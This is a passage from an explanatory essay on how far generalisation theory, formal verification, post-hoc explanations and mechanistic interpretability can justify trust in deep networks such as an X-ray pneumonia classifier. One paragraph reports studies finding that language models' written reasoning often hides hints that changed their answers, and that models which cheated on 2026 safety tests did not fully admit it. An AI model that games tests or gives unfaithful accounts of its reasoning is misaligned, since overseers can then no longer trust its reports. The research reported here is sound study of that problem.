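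The objection weakens Wilson's explanation more than it weakens the bound as a justification. If a network has low training error and compresses well in a code chosen beforehand, the guarantee holds whatever the reason for the network's success. But the theorem can't explain why short descriptions so often fit real data. Wilson answers that real data also tend to have low complexity, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

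The random-label experiment also suggests that part of the explanation lies in the data. Only the labels differed between the two cases, while the network, the training method and any preference for simplicity stayed the same. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks succeed on images because images have particular statistical properties, and try to identify those properties.

One of these properties appeared in photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s, mostly of trees, rocks and a stream. They measured how much of the contrast in a picture comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine ones. If $k$ is the fineness of the pattern, the amount of contrast followed

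$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},\qquad \eta\approx 0.19,$$

where $A$ is a constant. A law of this form means that the pictures have the same statistics whether one zooms in or out. It is also very robust. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, $\eta$ changed only to 0.20.

The law reflects the many apparent sizes of objects in the world. Brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edges. According to Batterman and Woodward, ordinary training tends to select functions that are mostly smooth, which suits images like these. Correlations between pairs of pixels can help show whether two pixels belong to the same object, but distinguishing a cat from a dog requires correlations among three or more. Batterman and Woodward cite experiments in which researchers trained networks on artificial versions of CIFAR-10 that reproduced progressively more of these correlations.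 The results suggest that networks learn simpler statistics first and more complex ones later, though Batterman and Woodward call them somewhat preliminary.

If this account is correct, networks should do worse on data without such structure, of which tables are the main example. In a table of patient records, the order of the columns is arbitrary, and neighbouring entries, such as age and blood pressure, need not resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do. Batterman and Woodward report that networks have done considerably worse on tables than methods based on decision trees. Some of their evidence dates from 2022, so newer networks may have narrowed the gap. A narrower gap would fit their account if designers had given the networks preferences better suited to tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a finding by Teney and colleagues that the preference for simplicity in standard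 networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables.

Batterman and Woodward's account is therefore the most convincing of the three, at least for images, but it is also the least general. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat, because researchers would have to study each kind of data separately instead of relying on one principle for all of them.

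### What a theory could add to a test

A theory would add very little for the hospital where the X-ray network has already been tested, because a held-out test gives a tighter estimate of its accuracy there and requires no compression. Unlike a test, a compression bound needs no films beyond those used for training, and it covers every possible model at once, so developers can revise the network repeatedly without invalidating the guarantee. But the bound is loosest when training films are scarce, which is when a hospital would most like to avoid setting any aside for testing.

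Such a bound also would not help the partner hospital, which has a different scanner and older patients. Zhu and colleagues give a version of their theorem for a new distribution, but it requires labelled cases from that distribution. If nobody used those cases to choose the model, the penalty for the model's length disappears and only a term like Hoeffding's remains, so applying the theorem amounts to running a held-out test.

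A general theory would not show that a particular network is reliable either. In this literature, "generalisation" means success on new cases from the same distribution, so a network that reads the ward labels generalises very well at the first hospital. The theory would apply equally to that network and to one that responds to the lungs.

But if a network that relies on the lungs and one that relies partly on the old scanner's contrast would get the same score at the first hospital, no test there can show which one the hospital has. A theory of which solutions training tends to find could help by giving the odds of each. The odds might favour the network that relies partly on contrast, because contrast may well be simpler to detect than pneumonia. At present nobody can calculate these odds for a real network. Wilson's account doesn't make clear which solution would count as simpler, and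 if Sterkenburg and colleagues are right, the answer depends on a choice of language that the theory has to justify.

A theory could also predict which kinds of data deep learning will handle poorly, whereas a test can reveal such a failure only after someone has built a network and collected cases for it. Suppose a hospital that has had good results with an X-ray network wants to predict pneumonia from a table of blood results instead. Batterman and Woodward's account gives a reason to expect, before anyone trains a second network, that the earlier success will be a poor guide. The hospital could try decision trees first, or require stronger evidence before relying on a network. In Woodward's terms, such a theory would describe part of the invariance of deep learning's success.

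So far, the predictions are coarse. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can predict some regularities, such as better performance with more computing power, but usually only in closely related settings, whereas physicists can apply what they know about gravity on the Earth's surface to the orbit of the Moon. Batterman and Woodward's account can separate images from tables, but it cannot yet predict how accurate a network will be on a given set of images. Inverting the colours of an X-ray, as Mount Sinai's emergency department did, leaves the correlations between pairs of pixels unchanged. Films from two departments could therefore match on these statistics and still differ in a way that misleads the network.

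## Proofs about a trained network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody will test. It starts from the weights of that one network, whereas a theory of generalisation concerns deep networks as a class.

### Proving a property of a small network

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that steers an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance $x$ to another aircraft and the angle $y$ at which that aircraft approaches. Two units compute

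$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x+3y),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x+y),$$

and the output, a steering angle, is $h_1-h_2$. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20 when $x$ is between 4 and 6 and $y$ is between 1 and 5.

No one can run the network on every such pair, but a program can calculate with ranges of values. The sum $2x+3y$ is at least $8+3=11$ and at most $12+15=27$, and $x+y$ lies between 5 and 11. Both sums are always positive, so replacing negative values with zero changes nothing. The output is therefore at least $11-11=0$ and at most $27-5=22$.

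This doesn't prove the property, because 22 is more than 20. It doesn't refute it either, because the output could reach 22 only if $h_1$ received $x=6$ and $y=5$ while $h_2$ received $x=4$ and $y=1$. The calculation doesn't take into account that both units receive the same inputs.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $y$ is between 1 and 3, $h_1$ is at most 21 and $h_2$ at least 5, so the output is at most 16. If $y$ is between 3 and 5, $h_1$ is at most 27 and $h_2$ at least 7, so the output is at most 20. These cases cover every permitted input, which completes the proof.

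Another remedy is to keep the formulas for as long as possible. Since both sums are positive, the output is $(2x+3y)-(x+y)=x+2y$, which lies between 6 and 16.

The formula is harder to keep when a unit's sum could be positive or negative. Suppose a network computes $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Adding the two units' ranges gives an upper limit of 2. If a verifier considers positive and negative $x$ separately, one unit is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1. But each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases, far more than any computer could check. Practical verifiers avoid most of the splits by finding bounds that settle many cases at once. They either find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

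### The collision-avoidance networks

The first notable application was to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original table of advice took more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and has 300 units of the kind described above. The developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a mistake between the tested points.

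In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the plan was to retrain that network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property needed correcting more than the networks did.

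The proofs were slow. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. At an annual competition in 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

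The winner's results on some of the networks were:

| Network | Approximate number of weights | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny versions of the design behind today's language models, and their calculations are harder to bound. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but ten of its answers to other questions were counted as incorrect, and the transformer set contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

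The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed the questions about the transformers and the 100-category classifiers, and had left out those that a simpler method could already prove. The results for these networks therefore do not show what share of ordinary images a verifier can handle. Certified accuracy does show this, because it is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. One network trained for verification classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks have scored above 95% on these photographs for years, so obtaining a guarantee still means accepting much lower accuracy.

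### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks because it gives up certainty. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the network on every noisy copy and take the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, this procedure gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

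$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 would allow one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers, when $R$ equals $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Changing the image by an amount $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, the original answer keeps a probability of

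$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than one half as long as the change is smaller than $R$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is about 1.16.

This argument does not depend on the network's weights. But nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit. This leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a certified radius is too large. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

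More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed network classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49% were certified at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it classified only 44% correctly, and 12% were certified at a radius of 3. Without smoothing, the same type of network classified about 76% correctly in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues.

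Later work has made this trade-off less severe. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an image generator to remove the noise from a picture before passing it to a standard classifier, which has 88.6% accuracy on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that better training methods raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 69% to about 97% at a radius of 0.75. But the trade-off remains. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, taking a vote among five cleaned copies of a picture instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

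### Properties nobody can write down

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only what somebody has specified. It is easy to specify that the steering angle never exceeds 20, but nobody can specify in the same way that the car recognises pedestrians, because the network receives pixels and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could extract the number and location of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem. Developers train networks because they can't program the solution directly, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) notes that, in general, specifying the inputs by hand is no easier.

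Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the most common approach, which checks small regions around the training examples instead of all realistic inputs. For the X-ray network, a proof might show that changing each pixel of one film by up to two brightness steps would never alter the diagnosis. This would rule out adversarial examples of that size, but it would not show that the diagnosis is right. The same could be proved about a program that labels every film "no pneumonia". The proof also would not cover the same patient's film from a new scanner, which would probably differ by much more.

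Some useful properties can be stated in terms of pixels. The engineer who covered the ward labels learned how the network performed without them. A proof could show that nothing printed in that corner of a given film would change the network's diagnosis. But she would first have to suspect that the corner mattered, and the proof would cover only the films she checked.

Text raises a similar problem. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network classifies them, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks a box of numbers that contains many rewordings of one sentence. The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. However, a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

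### Proving something else instead

One reply is to verify only networks whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as the distances and speeds in ACAS Xu, but the proof must still cover the property that matters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most earlier proofs concerned a single piece of advice, whereas safety depends on how the aircraft moves as the advice changes from second to second. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to find the situations that could lead to it. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line, they found cases in which the original networks allowed a collision. The earlier proofs were correct but did not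 establish that the aircraft would stay apart.

A second approach leaves the network unverified and encloses it in a simpler system. A monitor checks each command and hands control to a fallback if the command could be dangerous. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) includes it among the ways of reducing the risks of machine learning in aircraft. In a car, for example, the monitor could brake whenever radar detects an obstacle closer than

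$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 26 metres. The proof that the car will stop in time needs only this formula, and the monitor doesn't have to know whether the obstacle is a pedestrian.

The proof assumes that the radar detects the obstacle, the brakes work and the obstacle is not moving towards the car. It does not cover a child who runs out ten metres ahead. The approach also needs a simple test for danger and a safe alternative. A hospital could send doubtful films to a radiologist, but no simple formula would identify the pneumonias that the X-ray network missed.

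A proof can also include a model of the sensor. *Generate and Verify* (2020) does this with a program that generates images from meaningful quantities, so that the verifier can work with those quantities instead of pixels. The 2026 competition included a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its designers joined it to an image generator, and the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The winner settled all 60 questions about this network, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a snowy taxiway if the generator never produces one. Only comparisons with real photographs can show how closely the generator matches the camera.

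*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network as part of the specification. A verifier could then try to prove that whenever the second network recognises a stop sign, the driving network slows the car. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a component to recognise a property of the input, and applied the method to a network that Audi had developed to choose a car's next position. Such a proof shows that two networks agree. If both fail to detect a stop sign half hidden by a branch, the property still holds and the car doesn't slow down. Training them on different data reduces this risk, but Littlewood and Strigini's warning about separately written programs also applies, since some inputs are hard for every version.

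### Justification without explanation

Where someone can state the right property, a proof justifies a stronger claim than any test. Even if the network read the 300,000 films the hospital would need without a miss, that would only put a limit on the failure rate, whereas a proof rules out failure throughout the stated set. But a proof can give grounds for believing a claim without explaining why it is true, a distinction Hempel drew. The proof of the ACAS Xu property that took 110 hours required splitting the problem into cases about 1.5 million times. Someone who read every case would learn that none broke the rule, but might find no common reason.

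Since nobody can survey so many cases, an engineer who accepts the proof is relying on the program that produced it. This is a reliabilist justification, and verifiers have a good but imperfect record. The competition's winner gave one incorrect answer, and the program in fourth place gave 94. Many verifiers also reason as if arithmetic were exact, although computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require verifiers to produce a proof along with each such claim.

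Some proofs also explain why a limit holds. Splitting the range of $y$ showed that the small steering network's output never exceeds 20, but not what would happen if the other aircraft were further away. The formula $x+2y$ shows that the output grows with both inputs. An engineer can use it to work out that the limit would still hold at any distance up to 10 and could fail beyond that. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to build similarly compact proofs for larger networks by understanding the networks' parts.

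## Explanations of single outputs

Nobody has a formula as compact as $x+2y$ for the X-ray network, but a doctor reading one X-ray may not need a formula. She wants to know why the network labelled this X-ray "pneumonia". A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the network, can give her an answer. It supports relying on the network only if it is faithful to what the network computed, and popular methods often did poorly when researchers tested them for faithfulness.

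### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a network near a single input with a formula simple enough to read. For an X-ray, LIME divides the film into patches and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and then finds the patch weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2.$$

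Here $f(z)$ is the network's score for copy $z$, and $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies that resemble the original film count for more. The doctor sees only the few patches with the largest weights.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its input features. Take an invented model that estimates the chance of pneumonia, in per cent, from whether the film shows a shadow ($s$ is 1 or 0) and whether it has the label of the respiratory ward ($r$ is 1 or 0):

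$$f(s,r)=10+20s+10r+40sr.$$

A patient with both gets 80%. If half of all patients have a shadow and half have the label, independently of each other, the average estimate is 35%, so SHAP has 45 points to divide. The average estimate is 55% for patients with a shadow and 50% for patients with the label. Learning about the shadow first therefore raises the estimate by 20 points, from 35 to 55. Learning about it second raises the estimate by 30, from 50 to 80. SHAP averages the two orders:

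$$\phi_s=\tfrac12\big[(55-35)+(80-50)\big]=25,\qquad \phi_r=\tfrac12\big[(50-35)+(80-55)\big]=20.$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the points has three attractive properties: the values add up to the full difference, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, so programs estimate the values, often assuming that the features are independent. That assumption would be wrong here if most patients on the respiratory ward had shadows.

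A saliency map is a heat map over an image. In its simplest form, it shows the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score $S$ would change if pixel $x_i$ became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient as it does in training, but for the pixels instead of the weights. Variants average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, add it up along a path from a blank image to the actual image (integrated gradients), or discard negative values during the backward pass (guided backpropagation).

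### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

In their best-known success, these methods helped people notice that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

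Another example involved a shortcut that nobody had planted. A program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages but only 57% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. A version trained without many of these words was right on 89% of the held-out messages and 69% of the web pages. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first version, but most people recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, picked the second after reading explanations of a few predictions.

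Similarly, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that heat maps showed an image classifier recognising horses partly by a copyright tag on the photographs. In all these cases the clue was easy to see, and people knew at once that it had nothing to do with the right answer.

### Maps that ignore the network

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, randomizing the network's weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and drew the maps again at each step. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly did, even when every weight was random. In a second test, they compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible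 parts of the image for the networks trained on shuffled labels.

Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so a bird's outline remained visible in the map even after several layers of the network had become random. By then, however, the map's information about which pixels counted for or against the answer was unrelated to that in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced maps much like those of some popular methods. A doctor therefore cannot judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

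The checks are open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. This supports the method for images of that kind, but a hospital rarely knows in advance which part of an X-ray a correct map would highlight.

### What a feature's score implies

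SHAP has a different problem. For a model that simply adds up independent features, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\text{average of } x_i).$$

A patient whose shadow has exactly average density gets a value of zero for density, even if the model relies heavily on density. A positive value can also mislead. If a model's score rises with density up to 0.5 and then falls, a patient at 0.6 may still score above average, and so get a positive value, even though a denser shadow would lower the score.

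Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are general. Their theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats features separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Imagine a tester who uses only these values to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem states that

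$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where each term is the tester's worst result over all the networks in question. Someone who tossed a coin would do equally well. The proof works because the values also depend on how the network treats inputs very different from this film. One can alter the network far from the film until the watermark's value is anything one likes, without changing how the network responds near it.

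A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify if a feature mattered locally, or if raising it would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images, with single pixels as features, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the network many times to answer it. For the ward label, that means changing the label and recording the score, much as the engineer did when she covered it.

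### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than 10% of the 11 most important words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but two gradient methods ranked individual pixels in almost unrelated orders.

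Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In 86% of responses in a separate study, participants either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the additive model, the gradient gives the weight $w_i$ and SHAP gives that weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average, so the two can rank features differently. They measure different things, and a bar chart of "importance" doesn't show the doctor which one is plotted. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree more often. This would make the charts less confusing, but methods that agree can still be unfaithful to the network.

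Retraining a network can also change which features an explanation ranks as most important. Suppose that shadows and ward labels usually occur together, and that two equally accurate networks rely on them to different degrees, one more on the shadow and the other more on the label. A faithful ranking has to put the shadow first for one network and the label first for the other. Unless it leaves the two features tied, the ranking can therefore change when developers retrain with a new random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for any kind of model. The instability comes from the networks, so a better explanation method could not remove it. A hospital that installs an updated network needs new explanations as well as new tests.

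### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The snow and the message headers were easy to recognise once LIME had pointed to them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would also reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in training images, including X-rays of hands from which a network had to estimate the patient's age group. In one version, every X-ray of a child before puberty had a hospital tag, and in another, a blurred background. They then compared networks that ignored the shortcut with networks that had clearly learned it, meaning that adding it to a new image switched the answer more than 85% of the time.

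When the tester knew about the tag and chose films that contained it, heat maps from the faulty networks highlighted it. But maps from the sound networks often highlighted it too, which would have caused false alarms. On films without the tag, the maps showed no clear sign of a fault. The blur was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it, because it has no outline to highlight.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Only one method led people who had been warned to reject the classifier.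 That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, such as "tag", so it depends on the user naming the right concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because researchers have no accepted way to score an explanation.

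### What explanations do for doctors

A randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether imperfect explanations can still help doctors notice a model's wrong diagnoses. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps were shown as explanations. A deliberately biased model, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and still lowered it by 9.1 points when heat maps were shown.

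The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps could have undone more than half of the damage, but the experiment shows that clinicians cannot count on them to do so.

Other experiments have tested whether explanations help people more than a model's prediction alone. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The group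 that got counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ to get another label, reported better understanding and more satisfaction than the other two groups. But the participants were not medical experts, and their satisfaction with the explanations is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but its participants saw only cases in which the model's advice was correct. Anything that persuades people to accept correct advice will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that would persuade them equally well to accept wrong advice.

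### A language model's account of itself

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better or worse, but those that cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests often did not fully admit it when asked.

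Written reasoning has an advantage over a heat map because it can be part of what produces the answer. The model processes its earlier words when it chooses the next ones, so a tester can delete or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need that step, however convincing it sounded.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that need no separate explanation, such as short lists of rules. One of her examples uses age, sex and number of earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Its three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and whose formula is secret. A readable model can also expose a fault in the data. Caruana and colleagues learned of the danger to asthma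 patients because a rule-based model trained on the same records contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk.

Simple models may lose little accuracy on tables of data, then, and networks have often done worse on tables than decision trees. Matching deep networks is harder on images. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) reports that many developers see a significant advantage for deep networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Rudin and colleagues have tried to narrow the gap with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. It was at most about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. But training determines what this network treats as similar, so a user who reads "this beak resembles that beak" still does not know whether the network compared shape, colour or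 lighting.

A hospital using a network to read X-rays would have to weigh the additional patients missed through any loss of accuracy against the chance of spotting a shortcut before it does harm.

### Useful falsehoods and severe tests

Critics of post-hoc methods often object that LIME's formula works nothing like the network it describes. Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. A standard account of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Such falsehoods, called idealisations, keep a model simple, mark what makes little difference and bring out one pattern among many. LIME does the same when it treats patches of an image that have little influence as if they had none. A loan applicant, for instance, may learn more from being told how a slightly higher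 income would affect the decision than from a complete account of the network.

This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations must fail in principle. But physicists have measured where the gas law holds, and few users of a heat map have comparable evidence about its limits. Fleisher concedes that many current explanations may not be well supported, and mentions the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) likewise accepts approximate explanations in science, provided that researchers test them and use them to form hypotheses.

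A scientist who wants to learn about pneumonia from the network can use even a perfect explanation to suggest hypotheses about the disease, but not to confirm them. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin point out that researchers judge reliability by comparing outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison uses any information about how the disease works. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough for someone who only wants predictions, so their argument is not an objection to a hospital using the network only for diagnosis.

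The hospital needs to know which explanations to act on. The philosopher David Watson argued in 2022 that explanations should face severe tests, an idea he took from the philosophy of statistics. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. The claim that the X-ray network relies on the ward label can pass such a test if covering the label lowers the network's accuracy, because the accuracy would probably stay the same if the claim were false.

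Post-hoc explanations can expose a fault in a network, but they can rarely certify that it has none. The claim that the network relies on no shortcut at all is much harder to test severely. A map that highlights only the lungs is weak evidence for this claim, because some methods would produce much the same map for a network with random weights. The shortcut might also be the contrast or blur of the whole film, which no highlighted region would reveal. A hundred such maps would add little if the method misses the same kind of fault every time.

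## Explanations of a network's internal mechanisms

If a network's shortcut is to use the contrast of a whole film, a heat map has no particular region to outline. But the network must still represent the contrast somewhere in the numbers that pass between its units. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts that carry such information, work out what each part does, and test their explanation by changing the part. They have explained a few very small networks almost completely, but their explanations of large networks are partial and have so far been more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

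### Testing a claim about the inside of a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of explaining a network's mechanisms into splitting the network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. The parts are usually features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity across the network's units that tracks something in the input, such as an edge or a ward label. A circuit is a group of features and the weights through which they affect one another.

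Suppose an engineer suspects that the X-ray network relies on the old scanner's contrast. She records the activity of one layer, a list of numbers $h$, on films from the old scanner and on films from other scanners. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives her a candidate feature $v$. This pattern tracks the scanner, but the network may not use it for anything. She therefore predicts that if the network does rely on it, removing it will lower accuracy on the old scanner's films. She then runs the network with

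$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

in place of $h$, which deletes the pattern and leaves the rest of the activity alone. As a control, she deletes random patterns, which should matter much less.

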